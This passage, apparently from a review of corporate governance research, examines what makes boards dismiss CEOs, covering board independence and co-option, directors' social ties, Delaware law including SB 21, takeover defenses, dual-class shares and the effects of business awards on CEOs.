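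The table shows how the chance of dismissal changed when performance fell from a share return 23 percentage points above the market's to one 20 points below it, or from the 75th to the 25th percentile.

| Rule | Companies not complying in 2001 | Rise in their chance of dismissal before the rules | Extra rise after the rules, relative to complying companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority of independent directors | 25% | 1.5 points | 2.4 points |
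| Independent nominating committee | 69% | 1.7 points | 2.0 points |
| Independent compensation committee | 29% | – | Not significant |
| Independent audit committee | 31% | – | Not significant |

The link between poor performance and dismissal became much stronger at companies that had to change their board or nominating committee. Changing the nominating committee strengthened the link even at companies whose boards already had an independent majority, and the effect was larger where the CEO had previously sat on the committee. This is evidence against the prediction that independence rules achieve little because CEOs and boards can bargain around them.

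Guo and Masulis found no significant sign that companies became stricter when they had to change their audit or compensation committees. This is evidence against the idea that companies with old-fashioned boards would have become stricter anyway because of public pressure after the scandals, since that pressure should have affected these companies too. The estimates still call for caution because they depend partly on what happened at the companies that already complied. Among the worst-performing third of companies, the dismissal rate rose at those that had to change, but it fell somewhat at those that already complied. Even after the rules, a large fall in performance raised the chance of dismissal by only a few percentage points.

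### Directors who arrived after the chief executive

Coles and colleagues measure the CEO's influence on the board by the share of co-opted directors, whether or not those directors count as independent:

co-option = number of co-opted directors / board size

Suppose a new CEO inherits a board of ten, seven of them independent. Over the next six years, four independent directors and one insider leave, and the company replaces each with someone of the same kind. The board is still 70 percent independent, but co-option, the share of directors who joined after the CEO took office, has risen from 0 to 0.5. Only three independent directors remain from before the CEO's appointment, too few to win a vote on their own.

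The example is close to the average board in their data, which cover about 1,500 US companies a year from 1996 to 2010. On the average board, 69 percent of directors were independent and 47 percent were co-opted. Independent directors who were on the board before the CEO took office held 34 percent of seats. The co-opted share rose steadily with the CEO's tenure, while the independent share hardly changed.

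Coles and colleagues then estimated how the link between poor share returns and forced turnover varies with the proportion of co-opted directors. Their coefficients imply that when a company's return is 30 percentage points worse, the odds of a forced departure rise by about 90 percent if no director is co-opted, about 43 percent at the average level of co-option, and only 4 percent if every director is co-opted. The proportion of independent directors made no significant difference to this link. But when they divided independent directors by whether they had joined before the CEO, the link was stronger on boards with a larger proportion who had, and weaker on boards with a larger proportion who were co-opted.

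The results concern how boards respond to bad performance and do not show that co-opted boards dismiss fewer CEOs overall. At a given level of performance, a forced departure was more likely when co-option was higher. This is probably partly an artifact, because the main estimates compare different years at the same company and include only companies that had at least one forced departure. Co-option usually peaks in a CEO's last year, which is also the only year in which the CEO can leave.

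### Is co-option the cause?

Co-option rises almost automatically with tenure, so it may only reflect how long the CEO has served. A CEO of twelve years may be hard to dismiss because of a good record, whoever sits on the board. To address this, Coles and colleagues controlled for tenure throughout, repeated the analysis with only the part of co-option that tenure does not predict, and replaced co-option with tenure to see whether tenure alone gave the same results.

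The evidence that co-option matters apart from tenure is weakest for dismissal. Controlling for tenure accounts for differences in long-serving CEOs' average risk of dismissal, but not for differences in how much poor performance raises that risk. When the test used only the part of co-option that tenure does not predict, the effect on this link was significant only at the 10 percent level, and it was no longer significant once other features of the board could also affect the link. The evidence was stronger when co-opted directors who had served longer were given more weight. Tenure, used in place of co-option, also predicted a weaker link between poor performance and dismissal. It did not reproduce the results for CEO pay, which was about 22 percent higher with a fully co-opted board than with no co-opted directors.

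The definition of forced turnover is another problem. Coles and colleagues counted all departures before age 60, and no later ones, as forced. Jenter and Lewellen attribute much of the apparent safety of long-serving CEOs to a looser version of this age cutoff, and CEOs with highly co-opted boards have usually served for longer.

The 2003 rules help avoid some of these difficulties. Companies without an independent majority mostly complied by adding new independent directors, which raised co-option for reasons unrelated to the CEO's record. Using this change, Coles and colleagues again found that co-option weakened the response to poor performance. The estimated effect was more than four times as large as in the main analysis, but it was imprecise and significant only at the 10 percent level.

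This seems to conflict with Guo and Masulis's finding that boards became more responsive at the same kind of company, but both could be right if a new independent director monitors better than an insider but worse than an independent director who was there before the CEO. It also matters who chose the new directors. The co-option measure does not distinguish a CEO's old friend from a stranger whom an independent committee found, and it would even count a director whom an activist investor had forced onto the board.

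Co-option probably weakens oversight somewhat, but the estimate that it can almost eliminate the board's response to poor performance is too high to accept as it stands. Co-option may also have benefits. Coles and colleagues report preliminary evidence that it is associated with higher company value where CEOs need to invest in company-specific skills, perhaps because a secure CEO is more willing to invest in them.

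### Allies in the executive team

A CEO who loses influence over the board can look for it among the other top executives. In *Unintended Consequences of the Independent Board Requirement on CEO Power*, Kim and Lu (2010) calculated the share of the four highest-paid executives below the CEO who had been hired or promoted during the CEO's tenure. They estimated the normal share from how long the CEO and the other executives had served, whether the CEO came from outside, and similar factors. If a CEO had brought in three of the four, or 75 percent, when 60 percent would be normal, the abnormal share would be 15 percentage points.

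After the 2003 rules, this abnormal share rose by 23 percent of a standard deviation at companies that had lacked an independent majority, and did not change at the others. CEOs at the affected companies also chose more people they had worked with before. Executive turnover was no higher at these companies, so the CEOs seem to have been more selective about whom they hired or promoted.

Directors rely on the CEO's subordinates for information and often look among them for a successor, so a team of allies can make a CEO harder to judge and replace, even if the board is fully independent. Kim and Lu did not test the effect on dismissal, but they found that at affected companies, a one-standard-deviation increase in the cumulative abnormal share was associated with a 0.22 percentage point lower share-price reaction to acquisition bids, compared with an average reaction of 0.5 percent. Company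 value relative to assets was also lower.

The increase was modest and appeared only at companies under weak outside pressure, such as those with little competition or no large shareholder on the board. A CEO may also hire former colleagues because they work well together. The evidence suggests that some CEOs partly offset the rules, but it is too weak to show that they canceled out the stronger oversight that Guo and Masulis found.

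### Shared schools, employers and clubs

Neither the listing rules nor the co-option measure covers personal connections between directors and the CEO. Two well-known studies used biographies to try to measure these connections.

Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim, in *It Pays to Have Friends* (2009), studied companies in the Fortune 100 between 1996 and 2005. They treated a director as socially dependent on the CEO if the two had at least two links, such as a shared university, military service, home region, academic subject or industry, or a mutual acquaintance. By the conventional definition, 87 percent of boards had an independent majority, but only 62 percent did when directors also had to be socially independent. Boards that met the stricter standard paid their CEOs less, tied pay more closely to performance, and were more likely to replace the CEO after poor results.

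The measure is indirect, so it would count a director and a CEO as connected if they grew up in the same region and both studied engineering, even if they had never met before the appointment. Counting strangers as connected would normally make a real effect harder to detect. But similar people may also share opinions about how to run a company, so the director may back the CEO out of agreement rather than friendship.

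Cesare Fracassi and Geoffrey Tate studied S&P 1500 companies in *External Networking and Internal Governance* (2012). They counted ties between directors and the CEO through current and past jobs (including seats on other boards), education, and activities such as clubs and charities. Companies with more powerful CEOs were more likely to appoint directors with these ties. Companies with more of these ties also made more acquisitions that reduced shareholder value.

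Fracassi and Tate used directors' deaths and retirements to test whether directors' ties to the CEO reduce company value. They found that ties do reduce it, especially where little else could substitute for the board's oversight. When a connected director dies, the board loses a tie to the CEO for a reason unrelated to the company's prospects. Retirements are weaker evidence because a director may choose to retire when the company is about to change direction.

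### When a tie improves advice

James Westphal's (1999) surveys of CEOs and outside directors lend some support to Adams and Ferreira's argument for friendly boards. He found that closer social ties led to more frequent advice.

Breno Schmidt (2015) tested the argument on acquisitions. When a company's directors had social ties to the CEO, investors reacted more favorably to its bids if the board's advice was likely to be valuable, and less favorably if the company mainly needed monitoring. This could reconcile the case for friendly boards with Fracassi and Tate's finding about bad acquisitions, since an average across all companies can hide benefits at some of them.

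A director whom the CEO trusts may give advice that improves a merger and still be unable to vote to dismiss a friend. Shareholders gain from such a director as long as the CEO is worth keeping, but may be worse off later if the CEO needs to be replaced.

### How Delaware courts judge friendship

Delaware judges usually examine directors' friendships in lawsuits over pay, mergers or misconduct. As Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors* explains, how closely a court reviews a board's decision depends first on whether the directors were disinterested and independent. If they were, the court normally defers to them. A shareholder who wants to sue on the company's behalf without first asking the board must show that at least half of the directors could not decide impartially whether the company should sue. Shareholders seldom bring such a case just because a board keeps a disappointing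 CEO, so these rulings affect whether CEOs are fired only indirectly.

In *Beam v. Stewart* (2004), a shareholder argued that directors of Martha Stewart's company could not judge her fairly because they moved in the same social circles and had described one another as friends. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled that ordinary friendship was not enough and required facts suggesting that a director would rather risk their reputation than their relationship with her.

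Later cases show what can meet that standard:

- In a 2015 case about the Sanchez energy companies, a director had been a close friend of the chairman for fifty years and worked full-time for a company over which the chairman had influence. The court considered the friendship and the job together and found enough reason to doubt the director's independence.
- In *Sandys v. Pincus* (2016), a director of the games company Zynga and her husband owned a private plane with its former CEO and controlling shareholder. The court thought that people would share a plane only if they were very close.
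- In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a director of the ice cream maker Blue Bell owed his career to the CEO's family, which had also helped to get a college building named after him. He had once voted against the CEO on whether to separate the posts of CEO and chair, but the court still doubted that he could decide impartially whether to sue him.

In each of these three cases, the Supreme Court reversed a lower court that had accepted the director as independent, so even experienced judges can disagree about whether the same friendship compromises a director's independence.

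### What SB 21 changed

Delaware made such challenges harder with Senate Bill 21 (SB 21), which took effect on March 25, 2025. According to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026), many saw the law as an attempt to keep companies that were considering leaving the state after recent court decisions.

One part of the law protects deals in which a director, officer or controlling shareholder has a conflict of interest. For most deals with a controlling shareholder, approval by either an independent committee or a majority of the other shareholders is now enough. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* notes that earlier case law had required both. Deals that take a company private still need both.

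Another part requires courts to presume that a listed company's director is disinterested if the board has determined that the director meets the stock exchange's independence tests and the director is not a party to the transaction. A shareholder can overcome this "heightened" presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts" about a material interest or relationship. Previously, meeting the tests helped a director's case but did not create this presumption.

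On February 27, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court rejected the first major challenge to the law, *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy*. It unanimously upheld the protections for conflicted deals and their application to past transactions. In a merger case, however, the Delaware Court of Chancery refused to apply the protections at an early stage because shareholders had allegedly voted on materially misleading information. The court allowed claims against the conflicted CEO and one other director to proceed but dismissed those against the remaining directors.

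The first ruling on the new presumption came on June 15, 2026, in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Ayers v. Foley*. A shareholder of Fidelity National Financial had challenged a $50 million grant of shares to the company's founder and non-executive chairman, William Foley. According to Sidley's *Heightened Means Heightened*, Vice Chancellor Lori Will held that the presumption also applies when a court decides whether a board can fairly consider a lawsuit. Some of the directors had served on other boards with Foley, done business with him or invested with him in sports teams, but these ties did not overcome the presumption. The case also concerned the directors' own pay, and part of the case survived.

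The exchange's tests mainly cover jobs, payments and family. SB 21 therefore gives more legal weight to the kind of independence that Coles and colleagues found poorly predicts how boards respond to bad performance. A director who shares a plane with the CEO could pass the exchange's tests, and a shareholder would now have to overcome the presumption before a court would treat the friendship as a problem.

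## Staggered boards, poison pills and other legal barriers

Shareholders unhappy with a CEO can try to replace the directors, but many companies have rules that make this slow or expensive. The best known are the staggered board, whose directors are usually elected a third at a time, and the poison pill, which dilutes the stake of any buyer who passes a set ownership threshold without the board's consent.

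Staggered boards and poison pills make it harder for shareholders or a buyer to replace a company's directors, but even a board with every available defense can still fire the CEO by majority vote at its next meeting. These defenses may help a CEO a lot if the directors are loyal or merely passive, but they don't help once the directors have lost confidence in the CEO.

Concern about such rules goes back to the legal scholar Henry Manne, who argued in 1965 that the threat of takeover disciplines managers, because a buyer can profit by acquiring a badly run company and running it better. Some CEOs do lose their jobs in takeovers. Kaplan and Minton found a noticeably higher turnover rate when they counted mergers, bankruptcies and delistings, although many of the mergers were probably friendly.

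### A hostile bid against both defenses

A typical pill lets every shareholder except the buyer purchase new shares at a discount once the buyer's stake reaches a threshold, often 10 or 15 percent. Suppose a company has 100 million shares worth $50 each, and a buyer acquires 15 million of them. The pill then lets the other shareholders buy one new share at $25 for each share they own. If they all do, the buyer's stake falls from 15 to about 8 percent, and its value falls from $750 million to about $578 million. Buyers therefore stop below the threshold and try to get the pill canceled, which only the board can do.

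If the board refuses, the buyer has to replace a majority of the directors. Under Delaware law, shareholders can remove members of a staggered board early only for cause, such as serious misconduct, unless the charter says otherwise. The buyer must therefore wait for elections. With nine directors in three groups and a meeting every May, a bid might go like this:

1. In January, the buyer offers $65 a share. The board rejects the offer and keeps the pill.
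2. In May, the buyer's candidates win all three seats up for election. The other six directors still have a majority, so the pill and the CEO stay.
3. The buyer keeps the offer and its financing in place for another year, while the company's value and the buyer's own plans may change.
4. The following May, the buyer's candidates win three more seats. They now have six of the nine votes and can cancel the pill, accept the offer and dismiss the CEO.

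If all nine directors stood for election every year, the buyer could have won control at the first meeting. Shareholders who want a new CEO but no takeover face the same two elections. *Settling the Staggered Board Debate* (Amihud, Schmid and Davidoff Solomon) points out that the time, cost and uncertainty can deter a buyer from trying.

Air Products, an industrial gas company, tried to take over its rival Airgas in 2010. Its candidates won all three board seats up for election that September, and one of the directors they unseated was Peter McCausland, Airgas's founder and CEO. He stayed on as CEO, and the remaining directors enlarged the board to give him a seat again. Shareholders had also voted to hold the next annual meeting only four months later, but the Delaware Supreme Court struck this down. The three new directors then agreed with their colleagues that the offer was too low. In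 February 2011 a judge allowed the board to keep its poison pill, and Air Products dropped its bid.

A board can adopt a pill without a shareholder vote, even after a bid has arrived, so companies without one have what lawyers call a "shadow pill". News Corporation, for example, hastily adopted a pill after the investor John Malone unexpectedly increased his stake. According to *Shadow Pills, Visible Pill Policy, and Firm Value* (2026), studies of visible pills alone may miss part of the economic effect. By contrast, directors who stand for election every year usually cannot create a staggered board without shareholders' approval.

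### Two indices of entrenchment

Researchers often measure a company's defenses by counting them. In *Corporate Governance and Equity Prices*, Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2003) gave each of about 1,500 large companies one point for every provision it had from a list of 24 that restrict shareholders' rights. Companies with fewer provisions had higher values, profits and sales growth. An investor who bought shares in the tenth of companies with the strongest shareholder rights and sold short the tenth with the weakest would have earned an abnormal return of 8.5 percent a year during the 1990s.

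Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell (2009), in *What Matters in Corporate Governance?*, argued that only six of the 24 provisions mattered:

- staggered boards
- limits on shareholders' power to amend the bylaws
- supermajority requirements for mergers
- supermajority requirements for changes to the charter
- poison pills
- golden parachutes, which pay executives who lose their jobs after a change of control

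Companies score from zero to six on this index. Those with higher scores tended to be worth less relative to their assets, while the other 18 provisions had no such link to value. From 1990 to 2003, companies with a score of zero outperformed those with five or six by about 7 percent a year.

Bebchuk and colleagues chose the six provisions in their index because shareholders often voted against them. In 2003 and 2004, for example, 91 percent of shareholder proposals to end staggered boards passed. But those votes came at the end of the study period, when investors may already have noticed which provisions went with poor results. The index may therefore fit the 1990s better than an index designed in 1990 would have. It also gives all six provisions equal weight, although a golden parachute may make a CEO more willing to accept a takeover.

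The difference in share returns did not last. Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang (2010), in *Learning and the Disappearing Association between Governance and Returns*, found that neither index predicted abnormal returns from 2000 to 2008. They think investors had learned to expect weaker profits from companies with many defenses. Until about 2001, earnings announcements surprised investors and analysts more favorably at companies with few defenses than at those with many, but this gap then disappeared. Defenses were still linked to lower company value, as would be expected if share prices had come to reflect the weaker profits.

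The link between the 24-provision index and returns may also have been weaker than researchers first thought. In *Cleaning Corporate Governance*, Frankenreiter, Hwang and colleagues (2021) found errors in the data behind the index, and correcting them substantially weakened the link.

### Do staggered boards make companies less valuable?

A company's low value could be the result of its takeover defenses or the reason it adopted them. Directors of a struggling company have more reason to protect themselves if they fear a takeover. Economists have argued for two decades about which effect is larger, mostly by studying staggered boards. In *Boards, and the Directors Who Sit on Them*, Adams (2017) titled her section on the subject "Staggered boards and firm value revisited again and again and again".

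In *The Costs of Entrenched Boards*, Bebchuk and Cohen (2005) found that companies with staggered boards were worth less relative to their assets, and presented what they called "suggestive" evidence that staggered boards were partly the cause. They mainly compared different companies with one another, using data from 1995 to 2002. Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell later found that companies with high entrenchment scores in 1990 had lower values at the end of their study, even after controlling for their 1990 values, which offers some support for a causal effect.

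Cremers, Litov and Sepe (2017), in *Staggered boards and long-term firm value, revisited*, followed the same companies before and after they adopted or dropped a staggered board. They found no sign that staggered boards reduced value. Companies that invested heavily in innovation, or depended on close relationships with employees, customers or suppliers, tended to gain value after adopting one. They suggest that a secure board can make more credible long-term promises. For instance, a supplier may be more willing to build a specialized factory if a new owner is unlikely to cancel the contract next year.

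Amihud and colleagues challenged both results using data on up to 2,961 companies from 1990 to 2013. They reproduced Bebchuk and Cohen's negative result, but it became insignificant once they controlled for the other five provisions in the entrenchment index. They also reproduced the positive result, but it became insignificant when they split the data into two shorter periods. They did this because the method assumes that a company's unmeasured traits stay fixed, and those traits can change over 23 years. They concluded that staggered boards help some companies, hurt others and have no significant effect on average.

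In *Is the Staggered Board Debate Really Settled?*, Cremers, Sepe and Masconale replied that these tests were too weak to find an effect. They built artificial samples that resembled the real data but contained a known effect, and the tests were still unlikely to detect it. This is a serious problem because companies seldom change their board structure, and splitting the data leaves even fewer changes in each half. The positive result is also open to doubt, because companies choose when to adopt or drop a staggered board, and one that drops it under pressure from investors may already be heading for trouble.

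The Airgas case provided a cleaner test. In October 2010 a lower court upheld the early annual meeting, which also weakened staggered boards at other Delaware companies. The Supreme Court reversed the decision in November. Cohen and Wang compared share-price reactions to the two rulings and concluded that investors thought staggered boards reduced value. Amihud and Stoyanov disputed the statistics, which Cohen and Wang defended in *Reexamining staggered boards and shareholder value* (2017). Even if the result is right, it shows only what investors believed at the time about one group of companies.

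Amihud et al. and Cremers et al. both now reject the simple comparison between companies with and without staggered boards. Staggered boards probably have a modest average effect on company value, and it is still uncertain whether that effect is positive or negative.

### Why state takeover laws are a poor test

To avoid the problem that companies choose their own defenses, other researchers have studied state laws. During the 1980s and 1990s, many states passed "business combination" laws, which make a hostile buyer wait, typically three to five years, before merging with the target. If states passed these laws for reasons unrelated to any one company, later changes in companies' behavior might show the effect of protection from takeovers.

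*Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments* (Karpoff and Wittry, 2015) identified several problems with this approach. Until the US Supreme Court effectively struck them down in 1982, older laws in 38 states had made takeovers very difficult, so many companies in the "before" group were heavily protected. Some companies had lobbied for the new laws. Others already had strong defenses, so the new laws added little to their protection.

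Karpoff and Wittry repeated earlier tests of seven outcomes, including profitability, investment and debt, with controls for these problems. The effect of business combination laws became insignificant for four of the seven. Among companies that already had their own defenses, it was insignificant for all seven. The version published in 2018, *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, makes the same basic argument.

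*State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much* (Baker, 2025) used newer statistical methods and found little evidence that state antitakeover laws had any consistent effect on companies. This makes sense if nearly every board could already adopt a poison pill, because the laws would then have added almost no protection. The finding therefore does not show that protection from takeovers is harmless.

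### Do these defenses reduce dismissals?

Fisman, Khurana and colleagues (2014) tested the link with dismissal directly in *Governance and CEO Turnover*. They studied S&P 1500 companies from 1994 to 2007 and counted a departure as forced if the CEO left before age 60, had not died and did not become CEO of another company in the data. By that loose definition, companies forced out 4.3 percent of CEOs a year.

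Companies with more of the 24 provisions were not significantly less likely to dismiss their CEOs. Among CEOs in their first five years, each extra provision lowered the odds of dismissal by about 4 percent, and ten lowered them by about a third, but this effect was significant only at the 10 percent level after controlling for year and industry. The 24 provisions made no significant difference for longer-serving CEOs, and on the six-provision index, each extra provision raised their odds of dismissal by 14 percent. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that legal defenses explain why long-serving CEOs keep their jobs.

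### Protection from mistaken firings

Fisman and colleagues argue that protecting the board from shareholders is not the same as protecting the CEO from the board. Directors may know that a bad year was bad luck when shareholders do not, and a board that fears its shareholders may then fire a capable CEO to satisfy them.

In their model, directors bear a personal cost C if they fire the CEO and a cost S if they go against shareholders' wishes. Protecting the CEO raises C, while protecting the board lowers S. The directors know the CEO's true quality, q, but shareholders mistake luck for quality. If the average replacement has a quality of zero, the board fires the CEO when

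q < S − C, if shareholders want the CEO to go

q < −S − C, if shareholders want the CEO to stay

Suppose C is 1 and luck makes a CEO look either 4 points better or 4 points worse than they are. The table compares a board that can ignore shareholders (S = 0) with one under strong pressure (S = 2).

| CEO's true quality | Luck | Shareholders want | Protected board | Board under pressure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
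| 0.5 | Bad | Dismissal | Keeps the CEO | Fires the CEO |
| −2 | Good | The CEO to stay | Fires the CEO | Keeps the CEO |

The board under pressure makes the wrong decision both times, but it fires an above-average CEO only because S is greater than C. Fisman and colleagues concentrate on the opposite case, where the CEOs who lose their jobs through bad luck are all somewhat below average. Pressure is then harmful because it saves even worse CEOs who have been lucky. If shareholders judge the CEO accurately, their pressure improves the board's decisions.

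The two kinds of protection should produce different patterns in the data. If defenses mainly protect bad CEOs, well-defended companies should wait for worse results before firing a CEO. Fisman and colleagues found the reverse. At companies with 2.7 more defensive provisions (one standard deviation), the change in return on assets in the year before a dismissal was about 0.3 percentage points more favorable. Performance also improved more after dismissals at these companies, but both accounts predict that.

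They then looked at CEOs who had kept their jobs despite records that suggested a high risk of dismissal. If boards were right to resist pressure, these CEOs should have done better at well-defended companies. On the 24-provision index, each additional provision was associated with a return on assets about 0.05 percentage points higher, but the result was only weakly significant. On the six-provision index, more defenses were associated with worse results where the CEO was in little danger of dismissal, and with almost no difference where the danger was greatest. These results are better evidence that protection did little harm to boards' decisions to keep these CEOs than that it improved them.

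The benefits also appeared mainly at companies with newer CEOs and, on the 24-provision index, at those with more independent directors. This fits the argument, since those companies' boards can fire the CEO most easily and have the most reason to fear being rushed into it. But companies choose their defenses, and those with many defenses may differ in other ways that affect both profits and dismissals. Fisman and colleagues say the provisions may also harm companies in other ways, such as letting CEOs extract more pay.

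### How common the barriers are now

In the early 2000s, most listed US companies had staggered boards, and 54 to 59 percent of the companies that Bebchuk and colleagues studied had poison pills. Institutional investors then pressed companies to drop both, and a project at Harvard Law School campaigned against staggered boards in the S&P 500. In *Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited*, Cremers and Sepe (2016) urged the firms that advise investors on voting to reconsider their blanket opposition, but the decline continued.

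In 2025 and 2026, only about one in ten S&P 500 companies had a staggered board, and very few had a poison pill in place. Staggered boards remain much more common among smaller and newly listed companies, and almost any board can still adopt a pill when a buyer appears.

Staggered boards have become less common at large companies. Forced departures seem to have become more common, but they still remove only a few percent of CEOs a year. If staggered boards had been a main reason for the low dismissal rate, their decline should have raised it sharply. Legal barriers probably matter most at companies where shareholders want a new CEO and the board refuses.

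### Dual-class shares and moves to Texas and Nevada

Dual-class shares are a much stronger barrier. They give some shareholders, usually the founders, more votes per share than others. A founder who owns 10 of a company's 100 shares, each carrying ten votes instead of one, has 100 votes against the other shareholders' 90. That founder can elect the whole board at every annual election, so the other shareholders cannot replace the directors, even though the founder bears only a tenth of any fall in the company's value.

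Facebook, LinkedIn and Groupon all went public with dual-class shares. Google defended its dual-class structure by arguing that outside pressure tempts companies to give up long-term opportunities to meet quarterly expectations. Fisman and colleagues' argument partly supports this claim, but a controlling founder who is also CEO is protected from the board as well as from other shareholders. The studies of the two indices usually leave out dual-class companies, so their findings do not apply to these companies.

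Some companies have also moved their legal home out of Delaware. Tesla moved to Texas in 2024, after a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package. Coinbase later moved to Texas too, and Dropbox, Roblox and The Trade Desk moved to Nevada. All except Tesla have dual-class shares, which gave their founders great influence over the decision.

These moves mainly protect directors and executives from lawsuits. A 2025 Texas law lets listed companies bar shareholders from suing on the company's behalf unless they own a minimum stake, which can be set as high as 3 percent of the shares. Tesla set its minimum at 3 percent, a stake worth tens of billions of dollars. Directors are also harder to remove in Nevada, where doing so before the end of a term takes two-thirds of the votes, rather than the simple majority that is normally enough in Delaware. Boards in both states can still dismiss the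 CEO, and the moves are too recent to show whether boards will do so less often.

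## What happens after a chief executive becomes famous

Unlike takeover defenses, fame might protect a CEO whose own directors have lost confidence, because they may hesitate to dismiss someone the business press credits with the company's success. Directors may also watch a celebrated CEO less closely, as Hermalin and Weisbach's model predicts for any CEO with a strong record. Researchers have studied fame mainly through business awards, because an award has a date, which lets them compare the winner's company before and after it.

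### How the press credits one person with a company's results

A company's results depend on its employees, its competitors, the economy and decisions that earlier managers made. *Believing one's own press* (Hayward, Rindova and Pollock, 2004) argues that journalists give the CEO too much of the credit. In its theory, journalists celebrate the CEOs of companies with distinctive and consistent strategies, and attribute both the strategy and the results to the CEO's own choices. According to *The Burden of Celebrity* (Wade, Porac and colleagues, 2006), the theory predicts that the CEO then embraces the attention, takes credit for the success and gains more control over the company, while other people accept this because they see a famous CEO as an asset.

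In the Academy of Management's *Two Factors That Make Some CEOs Celebrities*, Pollock calls journalists' stories about celebrity CEOs "dramatized realities". The stories are basically true, but they are told to hold readers' interest, and they credit the CEO with a whole team's work.

Directors usually know more than journalists about who was responsible for a company's results, but press coverage can still mislead them if they treat it as independent evidence. Suppose a board uses the updating formula from Hermalin's model, starts with an estimate of 0 for the CEO's ability, and gives that estimate the same weight as each new result. A result of 1 raises the estimate to 0.5. If a magazine then gives the CEO an award for that same result, and the directors count the award as a second result of 1, their estimate rises to about 0.67. The higher estimate gives them less reason to monitor the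 CEO, even though the award added no new information.

### Why winners would decline anyway

CEOs who win awards have usually just had an unusually good year, partly through luck. That luck is unlikely to repeat, so the next year tends to be worse even if the CEO behaves as before, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean.

Suppose that a CEO's skill adds 5 percentage points to a company's yearly return or subtracts 5, and that luck adds or subtracts 10, with each outcome equally likely. Of 400 companies, about 100 will have both a skilled CEO and good luck, and will beat the market by 15 points. A magazine gives awards to 50 of those 100 CEOs. All 50 are still skilled the next year, but their luck now averages zero, so their companies beat the market by only 5 points. The awards did not cause this 10-point fall.

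The 50 CEOs who did equally well but won nothing show how large the fall would have been without an award. If the winners' companies drop further than theirs, the award may have caused the difference:

| | Award year | Next year | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winners | +15 | +2 | −13 |
| Equally successful CEOs without an award | +15 | +5 | −10 |
| Difference | 0 | −3 | −3 |

### Matching winners with near-winners

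*Superstar CEOs* (Malmendier and Tate, 2009), which became the best-known study of the subject, used this kind of comparison. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Superstar CEO Curse*, Malmendier and Tate listed more than 250 CEOs who had won awards from ten sources. Most of the awards came from national business media, through lists such as *BusinessWeek*'s "Best Managers".

Malmendier and Tate estimated each CEO's chance of winning an award from the traits of the company and the CEO, then paired each winner with the non-winner whose estimated chance was closest at the time. A winner with a 12 percent chance, for example, might be paired with a non-winner with an 11.8 percent chance. They also checked that the two groups were alike in most other measurable ways, including some they had not used for the matching.

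Matching cannot account for qualities that only the judges saw. If magazines favor companies that are briefly fashionable, winners' performance will fall further than that of their matches even if the award has no effect. If judges instead recognize talent that doesn't show up in the data, winners should do better than their matches, and the comparison will understate any harm from the award.

### What changed after the awards

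After the award, the winners' companies had worse share returns and operating results than they had before it, and worse than the matched companies. Regression to the mean alone is therefore unlikely to explain the decline.

Malmendier and Tate also found that after winning awards, CEOs spent more time on outside activities, such as sitting on other companies' boards and writing books. Their companies were more likely to manage earnings, using accounting choices to make reported profits look better. This could have hidden some of the decline in profits.

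CEOs' pay rose after they won awards, both in absolute terms and relative to that of the other top executives at their companies. *The Impact of CEO Status Diffusion on the Economic Outcomes of Other Senior Managers* (Graffin, Wade and colleagues, 2008) found that executives who worked for a high-status CEO also earned more. The two findings are compatible, because the gap would still widen if an award raised the CEO's pay by 20 percent and the other executives' pay by 5 percent.

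The harmful effects were strongest at companies with weak governance. Companies with strong shareholder rights had no decline in performance after their CEOs won awards. Malmendier and Tate infer that boards should monitor a CEO more closely after an award, whereas boards in the bargaining model monitor the CEO less.

This difference is the main reason to connect the decline with oversight, but it does not prove that the awards loosened oversight. Every CEO who becomes famous may want to write a book and join other boards, and strong governance may stop some of them. In that case, oversight at the weakly governed companies could have been just as poor before the award. Shareholder rights are also an indirect measure of oversight, because they determine how easily shareholders can replace directors, not how closely the directors watch the CEO.

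### Medal winners in the 1990s

Wade and colleagues had earlier studied a single contest that *Financial World* magazine ran from 1975 to 1996. Each year, more than 1,000 CEOs and business analysts rated CEOs on their companies' recent results and competitive position, the teams they had built, and their contributions to their industry or the country. The magazine awarded one gold medal, 10 to 12 silver and about 175 bronze.

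The study covered 278 large US companies from 1992 to 1996. Investors welcomed the medals at first, but the later results depended on the benchmark:

| Benchmark for the company's shares | First three days | Day 3 to day 240 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company's own past returns relative to the market | +0.5% | −8.2% |
| The return of the S&P 500 | +0.7% | +2.4% (not significant) |

The top row uses a demanding benchmark, which assumes that a company will keep beating the market at the rate it did over about 210 trading days before the award. A company that beat the market by 9 percent in that period would have to beat it by roughly another 10 percent to avoid counting as an underperformer. Prior outperformance of that size would be enough to explain the whole gap between the two rows, so the 8.2 percent loss may be mostly regression to the mean. Wade and colleagues suggest that the medal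 winners' companies were doing worse than they had in the past, but no worse than the average large company.

They also compared each company's yearly returns with its own returns in other years. Returns were 8.3 percentage points lower in a year when the CEO won a medal, and 11.2 points lower after controlling for the previous year's return. They argue that this control rules out regression to the mean, but it accounts for only one exceptional year, and a medal may follow several good years in a row. Malmendier and Tate's comparison with similar companies is therefore better evidence that awards do harm. Medals had no significant effect on the next year's return on equity, which is profit relative to the money shareholders have invested.

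Boards still paid medal winners more. A medal raised the CEO's pay by about 10 percent that year, or about $250,000 for a CEO who earned $2.5 million, and each medal from the previous five years added almost 5 percent. The premium for past medals depended on profits. If the company made a loss, past winners earned less than other CEOs with equally bad results. Wade and colleagues call this the "burden of celebrity", but it rarely applied, since only about 11 percent of the company-years in the study had a negative return on equity.

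### Distraction, overconfidence or weaker oversight

Famous CEOs may do worse because they have less time for the company. Their books and outside board seats are direct evidence of distraction, but one more board that meets about seven times a year seems to take too little time to explain a large decline by itself.

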